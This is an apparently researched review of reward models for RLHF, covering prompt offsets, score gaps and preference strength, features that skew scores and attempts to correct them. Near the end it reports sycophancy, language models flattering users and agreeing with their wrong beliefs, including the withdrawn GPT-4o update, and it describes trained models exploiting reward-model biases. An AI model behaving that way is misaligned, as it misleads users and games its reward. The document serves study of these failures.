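In the experiments, reward models trained on these cross-prompt pairs selected better answers by best-of-n than reward models trained on ordinary pairs. The advantage was greatest when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. But another reward model labelled the pairs, so the experiments relied on its scores being comparable between prompts. Best-of-n also compares answers only within a prompt, so the results don't show whether the new scores are comparable between prompts. With human raters, the method relies on people being able to judge sensibly whether a limerick about a cat is better than the answer "About 70 °C.", rather than just choosing the subject they like more.

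### Removing differences between prompts

Other methods remove score differences between prompts. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) listed "task/sample bias" among the biases to reduce in reward scores, noting that reward models are better at comparing pairs of answers than at grading single ones.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score with a rank. The rank is the share of sampled answers to the same prompt that the new answer outscores. The samples come from the reference policy, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. An answer that outscores 80 of 100 samples gets 0.8. This removes both the offset and differences in how widely the scores spread. These differences exist in practice. When Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts, the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. With 100 samples, their error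 bound puts the estimated ranks within about 0.14 of the true ones with 95 percent confidence.

After this change, the ranks of the reference policy's answers to each prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is harmless if the aim is to beat the reference policy on each prompt, as Balashankar and colleagues intended. Filtering a dataset by these ranks, however, requires assuming that the reference policy's typical answer is equally good for every prompt. If the reference policy nearly always got the boiling point on Everest wrong, the wrong answer that the reward model scored highest would still have a rank close to 1.

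*Removing Prompt-Template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chaojie Wang, Haonan Shi and colleagues, 2025) removes a narrower kind of offset. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe it, the method learns an offset for the prompt's template during training and subtracts it before updating the policy. This assumes that the offset contains no information about answer quality. The losses on the HelpSteer pool don't show that the method fails, because that experiment subtracted a different quantity and measured data selection instead of reinforcement learning.

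### Filtering, thresholds and averages

When filtering answers to many prompts, developers first have to decide whether the mix of prompts can change. If every prompt should stay in the dataset, they can keep the same share of answers for each one, so the offsets have no effect. For selecting the best answers overall, raw scores worked better in the experiments than scores with the prompt average subtracted. Developers should still have people rate a sample of the answers each reward model selects, or check the sample with a program where possible, and choose the model whose selection does best.

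A threshold should be set on rated answers to the kind of prompts it will be used for, and reset when the prompts change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30 percent of the answers to one half of the HelpSteer prompts, and the same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of the answers to the other half. On HelpSteer2, the thresholds for five of the six reward models kept 46 to 60 percent.

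Language models being compared by average score should all be scored on the same prompts. In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned different sets of prompts to five language models and ranked the models by average score, repeating this twenty times. In up to twelve of the twenty trials, depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the one based on all the prompts.

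## What the size of a score gap says about preference strength

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log odds that a rater would choose the higher-scoring one, so a large gap means that most raters would choose the same answer. It does not necessarily mean that each rater would be much happier with that answer, or that the reward model is confident about which answer is better.

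Raters can agree more about a trivial difference between two answers than about an important one. In one hypothetical pair, the answers are identical except for a typo, and 95 percent of raters choose the answer without it. In another, one answer gives the correct dose of a drug and the other gives a dangerous dose. A fifth of the raters know the correct dose and choose that answer. The rest can't tell and guess, so half of them choose it too, for a total of 60 percent.

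| What the better answer gets right | Raters choosing it | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spelling of one word | 95% | 19 to 1 | ln 19 ≈ 2.9 |
| The dose of the drug | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4 |

A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would give the typo a score gap about seven times as large as the gap for the dose. If training could improve only one of the two answers, fixing the typo would raise the average score more than fixing the dose.

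The reward model's confidence also affects the gap. If the network can't tell the correct dose from the wrong one, its best prediction is 50 percent and the gap is zero, even if every rater is a pharmacist who chooses correctly. A small gap can come from raters who disagree, raters who can't judge, or a network that can't distinguish the answers.

### The case for reading strength from choices

Choice frequencies arguably do reveal preference strength, because people choose less consistently between things they value almost equally. If their choices contain random errors that follow the same pattern everywhere, the share of choices that go to A shows how much more people value A than B. On this view the errors are useful, because without them every choice would be unanimous, and the typo and the dose would look the same in the data.

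The argument assumes that choices become more consistent as the difference in value grows. But consistency also depends on how easy the difference is to see, which is why the typo wins in the table. Giving the raters more time or training would raise the 60 percent for the dose, but this helps only up to a point. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Both corrections could win nearly 100 percent of choices, and the Bradley–Terry model would then treat them as equally important.

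For the score gap to measure preference strength, the random errors must also be equally large for all raters and prompts. A rater who values A two units more than B might choose A 88 percent of the time. If the rater gets tired and the errors double in size, they choose A only 73 percent of the time and the gap falls from 2 to 1, although they value A as much as before. The size of the errors probably also varies between prompts, because long legal answers are harder to compare than two greetings.

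Even if the errors were equally large everywhere, we would still need to know the formula that connects them to value. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) point out in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that the strengths in the original Bradley–Terry rule can be read in two ways. In reward modelling, the strength is e to the power of the value, so the odds depend on the difference between two values. If the strength is the value itself, the odds depend on the ratio. Answers worth 0.2 and 0.1 would then split raters 67 to 33, and so would answers worth 0.8 and 0.4, although the second difference is four times as large. Raters' choices alone don't show which reading is right, and Zhao and colleagues call such assumptions about noise mostly unverifiable.

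Finally, measuring how often raters prefer one answer to another takes repeated choices, but most pairs have only one label, so a reward model's estimate depends on similar pairs. The score gap for the drug answers reflects how raters chose in other pairs that the network treats as similar, which may include pairs where much less was at stake.

### When raters want different things

Raters can disagree because they have different needs, not only because of error. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received.

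Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer an answer that leaves out the grant, 20 percent prefer one that includes it, and nobody makes a mistake. The answer without the grant then scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. If leaving out the grant benefits each high-income student by 1 unit and harms each low-income student by 20, the average student loses 3.2 units. If the harm is only 2 units, the average student gains 0.4. The labels and the score gap are the same in both cases.

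With three or more answers, a reward model can score another answer above the one most raters prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. B then scores higher than A, because its Borda count is 70 percent and A's is 60 percent, although most raters prefer A to B.

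- A beats B with 60 percent of raters and C with 60 percent, an average of 60.
- B beats A with 40 percent and C with 100 percent, an average of 70.
- C beats A with 40 percent and B with none, an average of 20.

Training therefore puts B above A. The best-fitting scores predict that 58 percent of raters would choose B over A, but 60 percent actually choose A. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) extends the Borda result from the ranking to the values of the scores, which determine these predicted percentages. So even as a measure of agreement, a gap is reliable only if one set of scores can fit all the comparisons.

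Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop from 70 to 40 and A would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking does match average value if hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to the value of every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the information matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

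It is debatable whether average value is the right goal. Borda counts give less weight to extreme likes and dislikes, which hurts the low-income students. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Their own method can reveal disagreement among raters because it predicts a range of scores for each answer. An ordinary reward model gives a gap of zero both when all raters are indifferent and when half of them strongly favor each answer. A predicted range can be narrow in the first case and wide in the second. They tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the model wasn't told which criterion applied. Differences between answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in predicted scores when the model was trained only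 on helpfulness labels, 77 percent when it was trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53 percent when it was trained on both.

The ranges also helped catch jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. One version of the model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 32.1 percent of these prompts. When the researchers used the bottom of each range as the score, the figure fell to 13.4 percent, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2 percent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also predicts a distribution for each answer, which can have two peaks if raters split into two groups. A distribution learned only from choices can show that the groups exist, but not how strong each group's preference is.

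### Whether gaps match choice rates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) tested how well score gaps predict raters' choices. It grouped held-out pairs by score gap and checked how often raters had chosen the higher-scored answer. With perfect calibration, this happens for 73 percent of pairs with a gap of 1 and 88 percent of pairs with a gap of 2. Reward models trained and tested only on helpfulness data came very close to perfect calibration. Models for the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that raters chose the higher-scored answer somewhat more often than the gaps predicted.

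The researchers also looked at pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons. Good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two answers with high scores tend to have similar scores. The drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the gaps were wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated model would match only 55 percent of raters when the gap is 0.2. The researchers trusted their calibration results only for answers like those in the training data and scores within the range they had tested. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to produce answers that fall outside both limits.

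More recent measurements use expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by predicted probability and average the distance between the predicted and observed rates, giving more weight to fuller bins. Peng and colleagues report an error of 2.76 percent for their reward model trained on user reactions, compared with 8.81 percent for an earlier model, ArmoRM. They tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better. Before measuring the error, they fitted two numbers, a and b, on half of the pairs and converted each gap into the probability sigmoid(a × gap + b). The result shows that their model's gaps are a good guide to confidence once converted this way, but not that the raw gaps are log odds. Larger gaps did go with higher accuracy. The model was right on 87 percent of the pairs with a gap above 0.2, which made up about half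 of the total.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), Thies, Bengs and colleagues tested many reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model scores four answers to each prompt and should score the correct one highest. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce formula and left out the Ties category, which doesn't fit this format. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. This relationship was weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise formatting demands. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is less informative in these areas because a small mistake can ruin an answer.

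Both of these tests compare gaps with a benchmark's labels, not with people's choices. A reward model perfectly calibrated to the raters in the drug example would give the correct dose a 60 percent chance. Measured against a benchmark that always marks the correct dose as better, this would be 40 points too low. The 2022 study compared gaps with human choices, so the newer results neither confirm nor overturn it. None of the three studies covers preference strength, because their labels don't record it.

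### What comparisons alone can't determine

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the language model its developer most wants. Their proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gets a drug dose right but leaves in a typo, and the other fixes the typo but gets the dose wrong. A developer who runs a medical service cares most about the dose, while one who runs a proofreading service cares most about the typo. Both prefer the correct dose to the wrong one and the corrected spelling to the typo, so they give identical labels. A training method that receives identical data makes the same choice for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. More labels wouldn't help, because those would be identical too.

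Zhao and colleagues ask how bad the result can get. They treat a language model as a collection of ways of answering, learned in pretraining, and assume that later training only changes which way the model uses for which prompts. There are far more prompts than ways of answering, and the model can't always identify which way suits a prompt best, so improving its answers to some prompts makes its answers to others worse. The table shows a model that must use one way of answering for all three prompts. It follows an example in their paper, but the values are invented.

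| | A | B | C, if nearly as good as the best | C, if barely better than the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

C comes second on every prompt in both versions, so the comparisons are the same and Borda counts favor A in both. But C is the best choice in one version and the worst in the other.

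The general theorem holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For any pretrained model and any training method, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways of answering. This is a worst case, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary preference training usually does this badly.

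Both proofs assume that raters make no errors, so neither rules out learning preference strength from the errors raters do make. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work gets good results by assuming that the odds of a choice depend on the difference in value, as in the usual reward model formula. They prove that if the odds depend on the ratio instead, the worst case remains and can be even more severe. Learning preference strength from choices therefore still depends on assumptions about errors that are hard to check, as it did in the argument from choice frequencies.

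Zhao and colleagues give backtracking as a practical example of C. A model that backtracks goes back over its reasoning to correct possible mistakes, which makes many answers longer for no benefit but corrects some that would have been wrong. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without, and it chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. A language model stood in for the raters here, so people might choose differently.

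### Asking raters about strength

A small amount of direct information about preference strength can greatly improve the worst case. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that stays within a constant factor of the best result. The number of direct questions about value it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength in money. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing between them. The reward model then learns to make each score gap equal to the stated amount. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this leads to the developer's preferred model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, and if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying.

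The labelers never had to pay the amounts they gave, and each labeler's amounts were divided by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This removes differences due to wealth, but it would also hide whether one labeler cared more than another about everything.

In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to choose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts picked the model the labeler preferred in 90 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for training on plain choices. In a larger experiment with real training, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6 and 51.1 percent. Weighting pairs by the stated amounts widened the difference to 56.7 against 52.8 percent. The model trained on amounts did worse where the answers differed only in style, as one would expect if training had prioritized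 the pairs that mattered more.

A cheaper option is to ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Wang and colleagues had three to five people label most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, rating the preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better. Agreement on these labels was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely. Part of that rise is automatic, since the procedure removes disagreement.

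Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the grade m, which is 1, 2 or 3, in the loss:

- **Margin loss:** −log sigmoid(gap − m), which asks for a larger gap when the grade is higher.
- **Scaled loss:** −m × log sigmoid(gap), which has the same effect as including a pair m times.

On RewardBench, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, while the models trained with the margin loss and the ordinary loss both scored 91.5. This is evidence that the scaled loss improves rankings, but not that the size of a score gap measures preference strength.

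To apply the scaled loss to the drug example, suppose that each rater's label enters training separately, that everyone who chooses the correct dose calls it much better, and that everyone who chooses the wrong dose calls it slightly better. The correct dose then has a weight of 60 × 3 = 180 against 40, and its gap rises from 0.4 to ln 4.5, or 1.5. If every rater calls their choice in the typo pair slightly better, that pair's gap stays at 2.9, which is still larger than the dose gap. The new dose gap also implies that 82 percent of raters would choose the correct dose, when only 60 percent do. Including strength in the gap therefore makes it a less accurate prediction of choices.

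ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, needs only a rough signal of which preferences are stronger. The signal can be a stated grade, the share of raters who agree, or a rater's response time, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. The method sorts comparisons into groups where the signal should be meaningful, such as all comparisons by one rater, and ranks each group from strongest to weakest. The loss is lower when the score gaps follow this ranking. For two comparisons with gaps of 2.0 and 0.5, the formula gives the observed ranking a probability of 46 percent if the larger gap belongs to the stronger preference, and 14 percent if it belongs to the weaker one. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases.

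Kaufmann and colleagues tested rater agreement, stated strength and response time on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people labelled each pair. Using agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response time did poorly. The researchers suspect that the times were uninformative because raters also had to fill in grades and justifications. Speed can also be a misleading sign of preference strength, since raters can spot a typo in a moment but need time to check a drug dose. Agreement worked best, but an ordinary score gap already represents it. Using it would still give the typo a larger gap than the dosing error, as ordinary training does.

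## Which features of an answer move the score

Developers want a reward model's score to rise with the quality of an answer, but training lets the network use any feature of the text that helps predict raters' choices. Answer B to the Everest question scored higher than answer A, but it was also longer, more fluent and more detailed, so the two scores alone don't show which difference raised the score. Researchers can find out by changing one feature of an answer and scoring it again, or by looking inside the network for whatever changes the score.

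### Rewriting answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering to the user, fuller of jargon or laid out as a list. One rewrite turned "healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can leave other traces in the text, so they had the language model rewrite each result back to its plain form and compared the two rewritten versions. People also judged 100 of these pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair, to separate features that people like from features that only the reward model rewards.

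The four reward models in the study disagreed with the majority of voters on 39.4 percent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, mostly because they scored the vague or jargon-filled version higher when people preferred the plain one. They disagreed least about lists, which people liked too. They favored flattering answers about as often as people did, but often not on the same pairs. They disagreed with people on about 40 percent of those pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if both had chosen at random.

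Some of these tendencies can be traced to the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the preference pairs used to train the four models. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent, a slight imbalance that the reward models seem to have magnified.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the effect of length with school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct one, both under 200 words on average, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when it was unpadded, but usually scored the padded version above the wrong answer. Several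 newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded.

All five reward models in the study penalized expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The models also scored the same wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. On the Everest question, such a model could score a confident "100 °C" above a hesitant "70 °C".

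Fein and colleagues also tested what happens when the user suggests an answer. They used only questions for which the reward model scored the correct option highest when there was no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but it favored the correct answer only 60 percent of the time even when the user suggested it, so much of its error may come from unstable scores. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI favored correct suggestions 99.6 percent of the time and wrong ones 58 percent of the time, which is much clearer evidence of a bias towards agreement.

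### Looking inside the network

Rewriting can only test features that somebody has thought of. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann looked for others in a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data. At each layer, the model's hidden state for a token is a list of about 4,000 numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a large stock, here 32,000. These patterns, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a repeated phrase.

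To find a feature's effect, Riggs and Brinkmann removed it from the network's internal numbers and measured how the score changed. To learn what the feature represents, they read the passages whose scores changed most. Removing all 32,000 features one at a time would have taken too long, so they first estimated each feature's effect with a faster approximation, then removed the 300 most promising ones individually. They searched 2,000 preference pairs with especially large score gaps.

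One feature, active on "I don't know", lowered the score. Removing it raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score when an answer repeated earlier text or contained URLs. In one test, answers with invented URLs scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Some features raised the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score. Telling the user "you're right" and admitting an error also increased the score, both for that answer and for answers to questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

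Removing these features usually closed only part of the score gap, so the score also depended on something the researchers hadn't found. For example, punctuation explained only some of the score differences between their "I don't know" answers.

A commenter on the post traced the URL effect to the training data. Among pairs where only one answer contained "https://", that answer was rejected 940 times and chosen 199 times. If a reward model scored answers only on whether they contained a URL, Bradley–Terry training would lower the score of an answer with one by ln(940/199), or about 1.6. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, which would give a penalty of only 0.3. That imbalance therefore doesn't by itself explain the rise of 1.2 when Riggs and Brinkmann removed the feature.

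The comments also give reasons not to generalize from this network. Riggs called it a weak model that was poor at separating chosen answers from rejected ones, and guessed that the reward model behind ChatGPT would not have the same faults. The reader who counted the URLs pointed out that the invented test answers were unlike anything a chatbot would normally write. The network might score ordinary answers more sensibly. But language models can drift towards unusual answers during reinforcement learning, so errors on such answers can still matter.

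### Single words and small changes in wording

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score single-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, between about 128,000 and 256,000 answers, so the researchers didn't have to choose which ones to test. Two models from the same developer ranked the answers quite differently. One put "LOVE" first and had slurs and words for violence at the bottom, while the other put "freedom" first and had fragments of computer code in most of its lowest places.

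The researchers then compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 items with a human ranking based on 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. On average, two reward models put about 78 percent of item pairs in the same order, and a reward model agreed with the human ranking on about 65 percent. (These figures convert the study's rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.29, ignoring ties.) "Black people" ranked near 200th in the human ranking but averaged 6,591st across the reward models. Christian and colleagues suggest that terms for minority groups appear too often in rejected, unsafe answers, so training lowers their scores even in harmless contexts.

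Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive a word was, this held for two of the ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". They suspect that the reward model inherits this pattern from the pretrained language model, which tends to predict common words. But one-word answers give a reward model very little to score, and the website's visitors are not a representative sample, so these rankings are weak evidence of how well the same models score full paragraphs.

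Rewording full answers can be enough to reverse their ranking. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly. The method finds the five tokens in each answer that most affect the score gap, and GPT-4o, instructed to keep the meaning, rewrites the text at those points. This repeats until the ranking flips, up to fifteen times. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the method flipped 41.0 percent of pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent reward model, and 37.8 percent for a smaller model from the same series.

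These rates come from a search for the most damaging wording, so random paraphrases would presumably flip far fewer pairs. The rates matter most for reinforcement learning, which also searches for wordings with high scores. The same study flipped about a third of the pairs by adding praise to the worse answer and a warning to the better one, such as "may be harmful or misleading". This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a sensible rater might also mark down an answer with such a warning.

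### Familiar styles and over-scored models

Reward models might also favor the writing style of particular language models, since much of their training data comes from a few model families. Fein and colleagues measured this with 4,800 answers and ten language models. For each language model, they compared the probability it assigned to an answer with the median of the other nine, then correlated the result with the reward model's score. The effect was usually small. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to roughly 1 percent of the variation in score ranks, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, or 4 to 16 percent. Some correlations were negative, meaning that those models' styles lowered the score.

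*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors for a few source models. It compared average reward model scores on 805 prompts with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. For all five reward models, language models with higher Elo ratings tended to get higher average scores. But Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter model, sometimes outscored models that people rated much higher. The over-scored models had all gone through preference optimization, which may have taught them to produce features that reward models overvalue.

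To correct the scores, Zhu and colleagues add the same constant to the score of every answer from the over-scored model. Unlike a prompt offset, this constant applies to only one of the two answers being compared, so it changes the score gap. They choose it so that the average predicted win rate matches the one implied by the Elo ratings. If every gap predicted an 80 percent win rate and the Elo ratings implied 40 percent, the constant would be ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.8/0.2), or about −1.8. They then relabel the preference pairs using the adjusted scores and train the reward model further on the relabeled pairs.

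The reward model with the largest initial mismatch gained 5.2 points on the chat section of RM-Bench, while the one with the smallest mismatch barely changed. This suggests that the correction removes a real error. But the correction uses Chatbot Arena votes as its standard, so the corrected scores still reward any feature that wins votes without improving answers.

### When a feature is part of quality

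Developers would want many of the features that raise scores. Riggs and Brinkmann also found features for staying on topic and using correct grammar. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features, so each one's contribution is visible. Features with positive weights included one for calculations and programming and another for ethical considerations such as privacy. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions from passages where the features were active. A feature for mathematical text can raise the score of a wrong calculation as well as a right one.

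*SAFER* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to safety data, compares how active each feature is in chosen and rejected answers, and finds features that people can recognize as relevant to safety. Preference data may depend on relatively few features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten plain-language concepts account for much of the preference signal in six widely used datasets. One of its examples is an answer in several paragraphs with headers, a format that could make a long explanation easier to follow but a short one cumbersome.

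Length is similarly ambiguous, because a longer answer can cover more of what the user asked. Even a rewrite intended to add only length may add content. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the longer answer about exercise also specifies jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. A reward model may score it higher because of that advice.

Fein and colleagues ask that a correct answer not lose to a wrong one because it was padded. They don't ask that scores be unrelated to length, which would be the wrong target. By their standard, the newer Llama-based Skywork model penalized length too much, even though its scores on RewardBench 2 correlated positively with length, at 0.27. Correcting the penalty raised the correlation to 0.31.

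### Removing one bias at a time

To make this correction, Fein and colleagues averaged the network's final hidden states for padded answers and for concise ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They removed the component along that direction from the hidden state before the last layer computed the score. For the older DeBERTa model, which favored long answers, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

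The same method reduced the penalty for hedging, but it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. In these networks, the signal for agreeing with the user seems to overlap with signals that help identify correct answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models with added pairs of answers in which the rejected one had the unwanted feature. This cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but disagreement about lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent and about flattery from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The models hadn't favored lists or flattery more often than people did, so training against these features made them favor lists and flattery too rarely.

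Correcting for one feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score minus a length penalty. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
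| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, and the tendency to give in to the user didn't clearly change either. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence, which reward models also tend to reward.

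The results fit that explanation but don't rule out a simpler one. Hedges take up words, so a model penalized for length might drop them even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score. The largest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, was also severe, and a milder one might do less damage. If the reward model's scores are read as log odds, saving 100 tokens would outweigh a preference of nearly 3,000 to 1 for the longer answer.

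Substitution is a risk beyond this one experiment because features of answers are often linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people describing a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favor answers that tell people they did nothing wrong.

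Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model, with identical results on a fixed test set, can lead to improvement, substitution or overcorrection, depending on which language model it trains. The trained model writes new answers, in which features can be correlated differently than in the test set.

They also retested an earlier length correction that had been fitted to pooled answers from many prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and score across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared only answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before the correction. Pooling the answers had mixed differences between prompts with differences between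 answers to the same prompt.

None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. They recommend testing each correction with at least two language models, using answers selected by best-of-n or produced after training, and measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery together. These tests would still miss a bias that had shifted to an unmeasured feature.

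## Why the preferred answer can be the wrong one

Correctness enters the training of a reward model only through raters' choices, but the score could still be a good guide to it. The argument for reading a high score as a sign of correctness has four premises:

1. Raters want correct answers.
2. Raters can tell which answer is correct.
3. Correctness outweighs an answer's other merits when raters choose.
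4. The reward model learns to recognize correctness, and doesn't rely on some other feature that often accompanies it.

If all four hold, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one to the same prompt. The Everest question shows how each can fail. One rater may choose B, the fluent paragraph about 100 °C, because it is pleasant to read and the true temperature doesn't matter to them. Another may remember 100 °C from school. A third may know and care that A is right but still choose B for its detail. Even if every rater chose A, the network might score B higher because raters preferred long answers in most of the other comparisons in its training data. The first three cases produce the same label, so telling them apart takes separate experiments.

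### Raters want correct answers

Developers usually ask raters to reward truthful answers. Anthropic, for example, told the crowdworkers who labeled its helpfulness data that lying isn't helpful, and asked them to choose answers that were both honest and helpful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what these crowdworkers rewarded. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. With the other features equal, the crowdworkers tended to choose the more truthful answer. They also tended to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices.

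A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them even though this makes its answer less truthful or its advice worse. People often like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated them about 9 percent higher in quality than other answers, both in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations.

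OpenAI ran into this preference in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Users who tried the update before its release liked it, while some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The update also included several other changes, so the ratings were probably not the only cause.

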